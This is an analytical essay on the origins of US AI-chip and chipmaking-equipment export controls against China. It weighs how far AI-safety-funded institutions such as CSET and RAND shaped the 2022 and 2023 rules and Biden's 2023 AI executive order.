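In legal terms, the rule of 7 October 2022 required companies to get a licence before selling listed goods to China, and it told officials to presume that they should refuse. For most purposes this amounted to a ban. Its main effects were as follows:

- AI chips: American companies such as Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their most powerful AI chips to China. The ban covered every buyer, even for harmless commercial uses, as CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), a critique from a Washington think tank, pointed out.
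- Chips made elsewhere: the ban also applied to chips that foreign companies made with American technology, software or equipment.
- Chipmaking equipment: the rule restricted sales of the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips.
- Supercomputers: it also aimed to limit China's ability to develop and maintain them.
- People: Americans who operated or serviced advanced chipmaking equipment in China needed special permission to continue, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank.

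IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, which describes the controls after BIS revised them in October 2023, adds equipment components and chip-design software to the list. The ban on AI chips applied only above a technical threshold, and Nvidia soon designed weaker versions of its chips for Chinese customers. Buchanan now says he would have set the threshold differently.

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from another think tank, CSIS, called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The ban on AI chips surprised people most. Doug O'Laughlin of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, told The Wire China that it was "a strangling". The ban was also the part of the rule that went well beyond what Khan and Flynn had proposed.

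People from safety-funded institutions had proposed the equipment controls, which turned out weaker than they might have been. Officials negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments rather than using the foreign direct product rule to block foreign-made machines. The two governments agreed in January 2023 to follow the American lead. ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider said in his interview with Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls took effect. Buchanan did not dispute this and said he would have liked to be more aggressive.

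### Five officials and four tests

Whether safety advocates made the rule depends on who counts as one. The table shows how the five officials named by The Wire China fare on four tests, which are stated motive, funding, career and arguments. Under motive, it lists the main reason each official gave in papers, testimony or interviews about chips and AI.

| Official | Stated motive | Paid by a safety-funded institution before 2021 | Career in the movement or its institutions | Uses the movement's arguments |
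|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Preventing human extinction, as well as American leadership | Yes, CSET | Yes, but also in US intelligence | Yes |
| Tarun Chhabra | Rivalry with China | Yes, CSET | CSET, and later Anthropic | Some |
| Saif Khan | Keeping democracies ahead in chips | Yes, CSET | CSET | Some |
| Ben Buchanan | AI's importance to national security | Yes, CSET | CSET | Some |
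| Chris McGuire | Denying China control of key industries | No | No: State Department and NSCAI | Some |

Only Matheny had a documented concern with catastrophic AI risk. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied threats to human survival. Davis quotes him as saying that scientists and governments neglected the subject, although "it's hard to think of a topic more important than human survival". In September 2020 he urged a House committee to support multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. This does not prove that his concern about human survival led him to support the controls, since someone who feared only the Chinese military could have given the same testimony. Buchanan recalls Matheny asking, once they had found the chip controls, whether they could "do this for 10 other things". Effective altruists often look for neglected opportunities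 of this kind, but many ambitious officials do too.

Chhabra comes closest to being a China specialist. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he argued that China is planning military operations against the United States and will put commercial technology to military use. He also said that language model development had been a big focus in 2022. He said officials talked publicly about nuclear modelling and weapons design because people found those uses easiest to understand, though such work used too few chips for the controls to affect it much. So expectations about powerful AI mattered even to an official whose stated concern was rivalry with China. By then Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls, so his account of 2022 suits his employer. Buchanan maintains that the public justification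 was entirely true and that the controls did not depend on beliefs about AGI.

Khan is better described as a chip specialist, since his papers are about factories, machines and market shares. Davis quotes his March 2021 Senate testimony, in which he wanted the United States to use controls so that "democracies lead in advanced chips" but also to work with competitors, including China, to "avoid races to the bottom". Safety researchers often use that last phrase for rivals who cut corners on safety to stay ahead, but economists and labour lawyers use it too, so it isn't strong evidence of his motive.

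Buchanan says he was drawn to AI around 2015 because it raised bigger questions than cyber operations did, and he did not at first know where it was heading. Like some safety advocates, he argues that a lead in computing power gives the government time. He thinks the government should use that time to adopt AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, whereas a safety advocate would more likely want to use it to make the systems safe.

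The Wire China groups McGuire with "other CSET alumni", but according to the Carnegie study, the State Department had lent him to the NSCAI before he joined the White House. He should not count towards CSET's influence unless further evidence shows he was at CSET.

Four of the five had worked for a safety-funded institution before entering the White House, but only one had publicly said that he feared an AI catastrophe. Matheny left about three months before the rule came out, although the plan was well advanced by then. Open Philanthropy's funding also did not reliably spread its views. It had warned about the pursuit of technological superiority, but in September 2022, while CSET's former staff were finishing the controls, Sullivan announced that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies.

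### Did CSET direct the controls?

Davis made his charge before most of this history was public, so he inferred it from published papers, job titles and the text of the rule. In a 2023 article for Jacobin, he cautiously concluded that the policy had longtermists' stamp of approval, even if it was not their direct product. He went further in February 2024, writing in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the controls gave every indication of being "carefully directed" by CSET, because people from there had called for such measures and then held jobs that let them dictate the contents.

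The interviews support much of this. The authors entered the White House, began work on the controls at once, and led the effort. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who was not part of the group, told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government on these policies. But nobody could dictate the contents. The team spent well over a year arguing with the Treasury and Commerce, and according to the Carnegie study, the debate and lobbying led to a more cautious rollout.

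Davis was less successful at identifying the people who mattered. Apart from Matheny, he named Khan and Kevin Wolf as the most significant advocates to come out of CSET. Wolf, who had run export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, became a senior fellow at CSET in February 2022, after the initial plan was ready. Davis also took Wolf's 2023 testimony to Congress as a sign that Wolf knew the drafters' motives. But the passage he relied on explains which legal provision BIS had avoided so that it would not have to ask for public comment, and a former head of the same office could have worked that out without inside knowledge. Davis's short list also omits Chhabra, whom several former officials describe as a key architect.

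The rule's introduction says that China uses supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and Davis also thought this could have come straight from a CSET paper. Khan and Flynn used both examples in 2020, but such language was common among people who worried about China's military, so by Van Evera's standards it is far from a smoking gun. Former CSET staff may well have helped to write the justification, as Buchanan's account suggests, but that adds little to the evidence that they worked on the rule.

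The weakest step in the argument is from the role of former CSET employees to the influence of CSET itself. According to the Carnegie study, officials did much of the drafting in relative secrecy to hide the scale of the plan from China, and used informal channels to the leading AI companies when they assessed the risks. Those channels could have given the companies some influence, including any whose leaders worried about catastrophe, but the study does not name the companies. The controls also differed from CSET's published advice. Under Khan and Flynn's proposal, Chinese companies could have kept buying AI chips for peaceful commercial use.

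The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a broader version of the charge. It traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments should restrict hardware to control the development of AI, and says that supporters of the idea gradually settled on China as the most important target. CSET's work on chips does not fit that sequence, because Khan's first brief, in December 2019, was already about China and aimed to preserve an American and allied advantage. Khan and Mann did say that later papers would look at how governments could use that advantage to make AI "broadly beneficial for all", which is nearer to what Open Philanthropy had hoped for. But the White House team used computing power to widen the American lead, and that approach became law.

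## Would the October 2022 controls have come without them?

When Chhabra, Khan and their colleagues joined the White House in January 2021, the United States was already restricting China's chip industry. Trump officials had blacklisted its leading companies, NSCAI was about to recommend more restrictions, and the new president wanted his staff to be tough on Chinese technology. The case that the October 2022 rule would have come anyway rests on these causes and the events of the next two years, which explain some parts of the rule much better than others.

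### What the first Trump administration left behind

In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, which bars companies from buying American goods without a licence. Officials accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, which draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts, reports that outside experts suspected officials also wanted to weaken the company because its 5G networks might help Chinese spies. The listing did much less damage than officials had promised. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that suppliers argued goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports.

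In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, which it used to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from selling chips made with American technology to Huawei. Kevin Wolf, the former head of export administration, told WIRED that this version of the rule covered non-sensitive goods unrelated to AI, and that everybody expected it to be a one-off.

The administration added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List in 2020, but on easier terms. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, states that BIS applied a permissive licensing policy and kept approving equipment sales to the company. Such approvals were normal at the time. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* reported that the United States required licences to sell certain chip technologies to any Chinese buyer, but approved most applications.

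The administration was stricter about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the smallest transistors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and in 2019 American officials pressed the Dutch government to block a sale to SMIC. The contract expired before ASML delivered anything. This may be the most important equipment restriction. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, says that modern AI chips require EUV machines and that Huawei makes only a small fraction of what the American-led industry produces. CSET could have had little influence on the restriction, because Khan's first brief on chip controls didn't come out until December 2019.

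The Biden team built on these measures. McGuire told The Wire China that the researchers had found a chokepoint in the supply chain and the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". Allen's account suggests the team also learned from the failure of the first Huawei listing, since its plan for AI chips covered foreign-made goods from the start.

Even so, the Trump administration never banned sales of AI chips to the whole of China. Nazak Nikakhtar, who oversaw export controls at Commerce for part of that period, said in GZERO Media's *The US, China, and chips* that AI had been a focal point since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which required the government to control emerging technologies. She thought controls should cover everything that enables Chinese AI, including chips and the equipment to make them. This is evidence that hawks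 with no connection to AI safety wanted the same things as the Biden team, but she said it late in Biden's term, when the chip ban already existed and looked like common sense. The 2018 law also required Commerce to list emerging and foundational technologies that needed controls. By March 2021 the department had not listed any, a delay that both parties criticized. Hawkish officials and the law had been in place for more than two years without producing anything like the October 2022 rule.

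### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Outside the safety movement, NSCAI is the most likely source of the controls. The secretaries of defense and commerce and senior members of both parties in Congress chose its commissioners, according to Nextgov's *Former Google Chief to Chair Government Artificial Intelligence Advisory Group* (2019). Schmidt was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice-chairman. The other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Chris Darby of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital fund. Trump's commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, nominated a venture capitalist, Gilman Louie, according to NSCAI's list of commissioners.

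Matheny was on the commission too. Nextgov described him in January 2019 as a former director of IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, so he probably got his seat because of that job and would have had it without CSET. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, had worked for Robert Work and later as chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, one of Trump's national security advisers, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project, the organisation Bajraktari now runs. McGuire led the commission's research.

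The commission's advice on equipment overlapped heavily with CSET's. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse export licences by default for EUV machines and for immersion lithography, an older method that can still produce chips at 16 nanometres and below. The endnotes cite a January 2021 paper by Khan for what each type of machine can do, and again for which tools to restrict next. These citations are strong evidence that CSET influenced the details of NSCAI's advice, so that advice is not wholly independent evidence of what Washington would have done without CSET.

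But the recommendation's aim predated CSET. According to Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions*, NSCAI wanted to make official a long-standing practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind. The commission's endnotes also cite the Trump administration's pressure over ASML. The commission wanted to extend that campaign beyond EUV machines, which were the only lithography equipment restricted when its report came out, according to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. On this point it went further than the Biden administration would. According to AEI, the 2022 controls left a gap that let SMIC and Huawei buy immersion machines and adapt them.

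On AI chips, NSCAI was much more cautious. It proposed that companies selling the most powerful AI chips to China certify that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance, and report their sales to BIS every three months. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably substantially damage the American industry. The executive order it drafted for the president described controls as a way to slow competitors and "not stop them in their tracks". CSET's advice on chips had been similar, so neither of the two institutions that Allen rated most influential had recommended the chip ban.

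A White House review of supply chains recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in June 2021, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Recommended by White House* (2021). Officials from CSET had worked at the White House for months by then and may have written the passage, which weakens it as evidence that the controls would have come without safety advocates. Still, equipment controls had also appeared by then in Trump's policy towards the Dutch and a bipartisan commission's report.

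### Sullivan, Biden and the events of 2021 and 2022

Jake Sullivan would have worried about Chinese technology without CSET. In a July 2021 speech to an NSCAI summit, he complained that America's rivals dominated critical supply chains and used that dominance to coerce others (Sullivan 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). This concern supports both restrictions on China and subsidies for American factories, and the administration pursued both.

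Sullivan made a bigger change on 16 September 2022, when he announced that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. This in effect abandoned the goal that NSCAI had asked the government to adopt 18 months earlier. He was speaking at a summit held by the commission's unofficial successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and made the announcement after congratulating its staff on their latest report (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

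Sullivan's doctrine explains the chip ban well, but it may not be a cause separate from his technology staff's influence. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, officials changed the goal because they worried that China would combine older chips to train AI, and Sullivan's technology staff knew the most about that in the White House. If the staff persuaded him, their views became policy partly through the doctrine. Sullivan might instead have reached the doctrine from his own general wish to outpace China, and the public accounts do not settle which happened.

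Four people with knowledge of Biden's instructions told The Wire China that he said to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. On the export controls, he preferred words like "scalpel" and "surgical". According to the Carnegie study, he sided with the NSC because he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Given that attitude, he would probably have approved tough measures from almost any competent staff. But he could only choose among the options that officials brought him, and the Treasury and Commerce were offering a milder one.

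The Pentagon had its own reasons to want chip controls. It worried that China's military was catching up, and there were reports that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped the military develop hypersonic missiles. Some former officials told WIRED that such reports concerned them more than AI did. These concerns could have led to restrictions without AI safety advocates, but they justify much narrower ones than the October 2022 controls. The Trump administration had already dealt with dangerous customers by putting them on the Entity List. Keeping chips from a weapons laboratory does not require banning sales to every hospital and online retailer in China, unless officials think listed buyers will always get chips through someone else.

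US officials had planned to use the foreign direct product rule on China before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and those plans at first influenced its use against Russia. The United States applied the rule to Russia immediately after the invasion. Eight months later it applied the rule to China, which extended the October 2022 controls beyond American borders. The war may have made the rule easier to use on China by making it familiar. Estevez told WIRED that the government "started using it like candy".

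### Why October 2022?

Within weeks of the controls, analysts were asking about their timing. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked why the administration had not waited for its allies and whether it had squandered leverage by not acting sooner. The paper treated Dutch and Japanese cooperation on equipment as imperative, which made acting alone hard to explain.

The chip market partly explains the controls. In early 2022 Nvidia was preparing to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip. According to The Wire China, officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it, and while China still had trouble making advanced chips. Every month of negotiation with the allies would have let more chips through. Estevez described acting before the allies did as a "down payment" meant to show them that the United States was willing to bear costs too, and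 talks with both countries did speed up afterwards.

China's exercises around Taiwan then gave officials a political opportunity. Nearly 200 Chinese military planes entered Taiwan's air defence zone in the week after Pelosi left. One former official said that this "enabled us to pull the trigger", and another spoke of an "enabling environment" but denied that the controls were a direct response. The dates support the denial, because Pelosi landed on 2 August and BIS published dozens of pages of technical rules on 7 October. Nine weeks was too short to write them and settle the arguments between departments. The crisis may have brought the rule forward by weeks or months, and it probably made the diplomatic damage seem smaller, since relations were already bad.

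CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls the 2022 controls "a bold act of bureaucratic foresight" because the government saw the importance of AI before ChatGPT made it obvious. If acting that early did take foresight, officials without it would have acted later, which counts against the claim that the controls were inevitable. The hurry to restrict the H100 also makes little sense unless officials expected the models Chinese companies could train with it to matter a great deal.

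### Did the controls depend on expecting AGI?

In his interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan called the chip controls "a long-overdue policy independent of AGI considerations". He said the government had justified them with uses such as nuclear weapons modelling and codebreaking, which the chips could serve even without very powerful AI.

His former colleagues told WIRED something different. Some said they were explicitly thinking about AGI. Others were thinking of particular AI capabilities, such as automated hacking or the design of biological weapons, and others of missiles. Some officials also thought a powerful AI system might help build a better one, so that a country with a slight lead would keep extending it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace goes further, reporting that Biden officials regarded restrictions on technology as essential to winning a race to AGI.

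These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Buchanan was talking about whether the policy is justified without AGI, and WIRED was reporting what motivated the people who made it. Concern about AGI could have led officials to adopt a policy that also made sense without it. The officials also didn't need to agree on a reason. The Pentagon could support a chip ban because of missiles, while a member of the technology staff supported it because of AGI.

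Buchanan had reason to play down AGI. He was defending his own policy when critics were accusing effective altruists of basing policy on science fiction. But his view is consistent with his 2020 article on computing power.

If he is right, the ban did not logically require a safety advocate who feared AGI. Officials who cared only about China's military, or about AI systems slightly better than those of 2021, had good enough reasons to ban the chips, and some of them might have done so. That makes it more likely that the ban would have happened without anyone who expected AGI.

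The weapons argument for the controls does not make it much more likely that they would have come without the advocates, because a good argument for a policy doesn't mean anyone will act on it. Governments had known for decades that powerful computers help to design weapons, yet no administration had stopped sales of the best US AI chips to China for that reason. Buchanan himself called the policy long overdue. The public justification also fits the rule badly, since weapons modelling uses few chips, as Chhabra acknowledged. The officials' belief in scaling better explains a ban on the whole country.

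Buchanan's own defence relies on a mild version of that belief, since he said the controls were a good idea "given the importance of computing power". Most of the drafting team seems to have expected AI to improve quickly and matter to national security, but only some of them thought AGI was near. The chip ban probably depended a good deal on the first expectation and much less on the second.

### Three worlds without the advocates

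Removing "the advocates" from this history could mean at least three things, each with its own consequences. For each, the useful question is what policies would have existed by October 2022 and by January 2025, when Biden left office.

Suppose first that neither Open Philanthropy nor anyone else had funded CSET or a similar centre. Huawei, SMIC and ASML would still have faced the same restrictions, and Matheny would still have sat on NSCAI. The commission would probably have recommended equipment controls anyway, though its advice would have been vaguer without Khan's work on which machines mattered. Other people were already studying the subject. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, a report on export controls for chipmaking equipment, came out in 2020, while Trump was still in office. Buchanan could have read the research on scaling laws at any university.

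Besides publishing papers, CSET gave these people a place to meet. WIRED describes Chhabra, Matheny, Khan and Buchanan as experts of varying backgrounds who crossed paths there. Without CSET, some of them would probably still have found government jobs, but they would have been less likely to arrive together with a shared plan. The ban on AI chips would have been hindered most, because it required several officials to hold an unusual view at the same time and keep arguing for it for more than a year.

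In the second world, CSET publishes the same papers but its staff stay out of government. Their absence would be harder to make up for, since CSET's work seems to have influenced the final rule mostly through people who took it into office. Estevez first heard about the plan from Chhabra and Matheny over breakfast, and several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to making it happen. The papers alone might even have worked against a chip ban, because Treasury officials who wanted to keep China dependent on American chips could have quoted Khan and Flynn in support.

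China hawks would still have been available to do the work. McGuire came from the State Department, so he would still have had his role. Liza Tobin, the China director on the NSC under both Trump and Biden, has said that Trump's 2025 decision to let some AI chips back into China handed the Chinese the "key to unlock their biggest constraint". The Pentagon and the State and Energy departments would have been on their side. Estevez had spent more than three decades at the Pentagon and thought that military planners would want China to lag behind whether or not AI reached a turning point. He told WIRED that he and Chhabra argued all the time but agreed on the direction. With these people in charge, equipment controls would have been likely. But by Estevez's account, the White House wanted to restrict more items than Commerce did, and without Chhabra's team Commerce's narrower version would have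 been more likely to prevail.

In the third counterfactual, the same officials are appointed but expect AI to improve slowly. They would probably have started from their own published advice to keep China as a customer for chips, which makes sense if a chip bought today gives its owner only a modest advantage. According to WIRED, some officials dropped that approach because they thought China's dependence was no longer enough when nobody knew what large numbers of the best chips might make possible. Without that concern, officials worried about missiles would more likely have used the Entity List or rules about particular uses, as NSCAI had recommended. They would also have had less reason to act before the H100 reached the market.

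This third scenario measures the effect of the belief that AI will improve quickly, which was not exclusive to the safety movement. Buchanan took it from public research. Some of the researchers had ties to effective altruism, but people can hold this belief without fearing AI progress, as many AI investors do. So even if the chip ban depended on that belief, it might have happened without safety advocates.

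The table gives rough judgements, based on the evidence above, for the four parts of the policy. Nobody can check them against what would have happened without the advocates.

| Part of the policy | CSET never funded | CSET's staff not appointed | Staff appointed, but expecting slow AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Likely by January 2025, with vaguer targets | Likely by January 2025, perhaps narrower | Very likely by January 2025 |
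| Ban on AI chips for all of China | Unlikely by October 2022, about even by January 2025 | Unlikely by October 2022, about even by January 2025 | Very unlikely by October 2022, possible after ChatGPT |
| Reach to chips made abroad | Likely if there was a ban | Likely if there was a ban | Likely only against listed companies |
| Timing | Later, by perhaps a year for chips | Later, by a year or more for chips | Later for both parts, with more waiting for allies |

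The row on foreign-made chips mostly follows from the one above it. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan, and without the foreign direct product rule, other companies could have had chips made there and sold them to China. Anyone willing to ban the chips would have wanted the rule, and the Huawei case had shown that it worked. The administration did not extend the rule to foreign makers of chipmaking equipment in 2022, so the team's presence seems to have made little difference on that point.

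### Was the chip ban more contingent than the equipment controls?

The history so far suggests that equipment controls were likely to come even without AI safety advocates, but that the chip ban was not. Many people had proposed equipment controls by early 2021, so the idea could have survived the loss of any one group of supporters. The chip ban had few open supporters. The closest thing to a public argument for it came from Buchanan, who warned in August 2020 that the United States was running out of time to restrain China's access to computing power.

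An example with invented numbers shows how much having CSET's alumni in office could have mattered. Suppose that a policy needs someone in the White House to propose it, and then needs the president's approval. With the alumni in office, equipment controls and a chip ban are both certain to be proposed, and each has a 50% chance of approval by October 2022. Without them, the chance that someone proposes the policy is 95% for equipment controls and 30% for a chip ban. If the chance of approving a proposal stays at 50%, the chance of adoption falls from 50% to about 48% for equipment controls and to 15% for the chip ban.

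If the alumni were also unusually good at winning arguments, so that without them the chance of approval drops to 30%, the chance of equipment controls falls to about 29% and that of the chip ban to 9%. The ban still depends more on the alumni, but the equipment controls, which everyone was proposing, would also have been unlikely without them. The praise for Chhabra's bureaucratic skill, some of it from the department that resisted him, is a reason to take this scenario seriously.

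Another objection to the hypothesis is that equipment controls, though widely popular among experts, were hard to carry out. To be effective, they needed cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. If the United States acted alone, American companies would lose sales that ASML and Tokyo Electron could pick up. The ban on AI chips was easier to carry out because it covered a few products and the government could impose it alone.

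Industry opposition is harder to compare. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that equipment makers were generally more supportive than chipmakers because they sold less to China. The Wire China reports that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired a well-known lobbyist and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies. The Wire China's account is more specific and fits the companies' later sales. The equipment makers may have cooperated in public while working to narrow the rules, as one person familiar with their discussions said.

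The equipment rules that would have come anyway could therefore have been weak. After the US put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it kept granting licences to the company's suppliers. An administration with less determined staff might have announced a presumption of denial for EUV machines, which China could not buy in any case, and left the rest to negotiation.

The largest uncertainty is whether the chip ban would have come after 2022 without the alumni. ChatGPT soon made AI front-page news, and Republicans in Congress wanted tougher controls than Biden's. In a 2023 review, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused BIS of too often putting companies' commercial interests first. AI's progress might eventually have forced Washington to impose a ban, in which case the alumni brought it forward by a year or two.

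But ChatGPT also made Nvidia far richer, and a ban delayed past 2022 might well never have happened. The 2022 controls caught the company off guard when, as Schneider recalled, it was worth around $500 billion. By 2025 it was worth $4 trillion, and its chief executive was negotiating directly with Trump, who had come to treat the controls as bargaining chips. Anyone first proposing the ban in 2024 would have been trying to take an established business away from a much stronger opponent. Chinese companies would also have had two more years to buy H100s, and officials could have argued that it was too late for a ban to matter.

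## How much of the later Biden-era compute policy traces to safety-motivated groups?

After October 2022 the Biden administration adopted four more measures on computing power. Three were export controls aimed at China: tighter chip rules in October 2023, limits on memory chips in December 2024, and a system for rationing AI chips worldwide in January 2025. The fourth, an executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, mostly dealt with AI developers in the United States. Influence on the order is not evidence of influence on the export controls, because someone who helped write reporting requirements for American companies may have had nothing to do with a ban on sales to Chinese ones.

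### The chip rules of October 2023

The 2022 rule covered an AI chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, so officials expected slow connections to make a chip much less useful. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with connections slowed to 400 and 300 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600.

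BIS closed this gap in October 2023. According to CSIS, it dropped the connection-speed test and cut the processing-power threshold by two-thirds, because many weaker chips together can do the work of fewer strong ones. It also added a test of performance density (processing power divided by chip area) to catch small chips as efficient as the best large ones. The new rules covered 43 more countries through which chips might reach China, as well as the foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China.

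Officials had argued about the threshold for months. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, a person familiar with the debate told The Wire China, but the White House and the three other agencies involved rejected the idea. Nvidia opposed any limit. A former senior Commerce official said the company might have had more say over the threshold if it had accepted one. Raimondo later warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

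Buchanan was still in the White House, and he and other former CSET staff may have helped to defeat Commerce's proposal. But The Wire China does not say who defeated it, and three agencies opposed it. Republicans in Congress also wanted tougher rules. Once Nvidia was openly selling chips designed to fall just below the 2022 ban's threshold, anyone who supported the ban had a reason to move the threshold. The 2023 rules therefore depended on safety advocates mainly because the 2022 ban did. They outlasted Biden's term, although in January 2026 the Trump administration opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

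The one piece of direct evidence that an outside group influenced the 2023 rules is a remark Matheny made at an internal RAND meeting that October. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he said RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important executive action that the White House was due to take the following week. The executive action was almost certainly the AI order. He did not name the export controls, but BIS had published the new chip rules on 17 October, so he probably meant those.

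The remark is hard to weigh. Matheny was speaking to staff rather than to the public or donors, but heads of organisations like to tell employees that their work matters. "Informed" could mean anything from supplying a threshold to sending a paper that somebody read. RAND runs four research centres for the federal government, so the analyses may have been ordinary Pentagon work that no safety donor paid for.

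### The executive order and its reporting threshold

The order directed agencies to take more than 100 actions on AI. Section 4, on safety and security, came closest to the concerns of safety advocates. It required companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that people could use for dangerous purposes such as making weapons, to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report their clusters. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the requirement for developers applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

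The order also directed Commerce to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. By default, the rule covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and were trained on a cluster in a single data centre, with fast links between machines and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster with exactly that capacity would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and longer in practice, because clusters never run at their theoretical maximum.

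RAND helped the White House write the order. Matheny said so days before Biden signed it, and a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. These details appear in a September 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Republican and an opponent of the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

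Cruz added that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress. The official, Jeff Alstott, had worked under Biden at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Politico called him a well-known effective altruist. He gave his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the order came out. The table compares his recommendations with the order's text.

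| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who runs very large computations | Made owners report large clusters, but planned identity checks only for foreign cloud customers | Close on reporting |
| Make developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Made developers above 10²⁶ operations report how they protected them | Partial |
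| Have independent assessors test these models before, during and after training, with power to hold them back | Made developers report their own safety tests | Weak |
| Protect companies that share safety problems | Set up an advisory board on AI safety and security, without legal protection for sharing | None |
| Make gene-synthesis companies check their customers | Planned a framework to encourage screening of customers, and told agencies to make it a condition of research funding | Partial |
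| Make them screen orders longer than 50 base pairs for dangerous sequences | Put sequence screening in the same framework, without a minimum length | Partial |

Cruz overstated the match. The largest gap is in independent assessment, which Alstott modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He had wanted something similar for some time, and in April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final. The order did not include a licensing system, though a president probably could not have created one without Congress.

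The figure of 10²⁶ is the most distinctive thing the testimony and the order share, but it doesn't prove that the order took it from the testimony. Alstott said the figure was several times larger than any AI system yet made, so anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models would probably have chosen it. White House drafters, who were his former colleagues, might also have given it to him. RAND's admission that it helped with the order is better evidence of influence than the shared figure.

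Some of section 4 had older sources. The rules for cloud companies built on an order about foreign hackers that Trump signed in January 2021, the day before he left office. The gene-synthesis provisions told officials to draw on existing government guidance. Alstott had wanted cloud companies to check anyone running a very large computation, but Biden's order applied this only to foreigners. Trump's order is at least as likely a source for the cloud provision as RAND.

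Open Philanthropy's money helped RAND build up its AI work, but it is hard to connect to the text. Cruz counted $16 million given to RAND in 2023. The first $5.5 million paid for a training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The other $10.5 million came in October, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), too late to have paid for much of the drafting. Matheny spent part of that second gift on a new centre for China studies. After July 2024, Open Philanthropy gave another $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which Alstott directed. Alstott sent his licensing proposal in the same month as the first gift, so the gift is unlikely to have given him the idea.

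Cruz argued that the government would use the order to control speech and protect the largest AI companies. Before it was issued, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that focusing on catastrophe would distract from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, and that licensing would entrench a few companies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones.

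Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. But in June 2026 he signed another, which asks companies to let the government examine new models with advanced cyber capabilities for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, though the review is voluntary. Trump came to want some oversight of frontier models even though his officials attack effective altruism. This suggests that advances in AI would eventually have led to some version of the reporting rules without RAND, perhaps a few years later and in a weaker form.

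### The limits on memory chips

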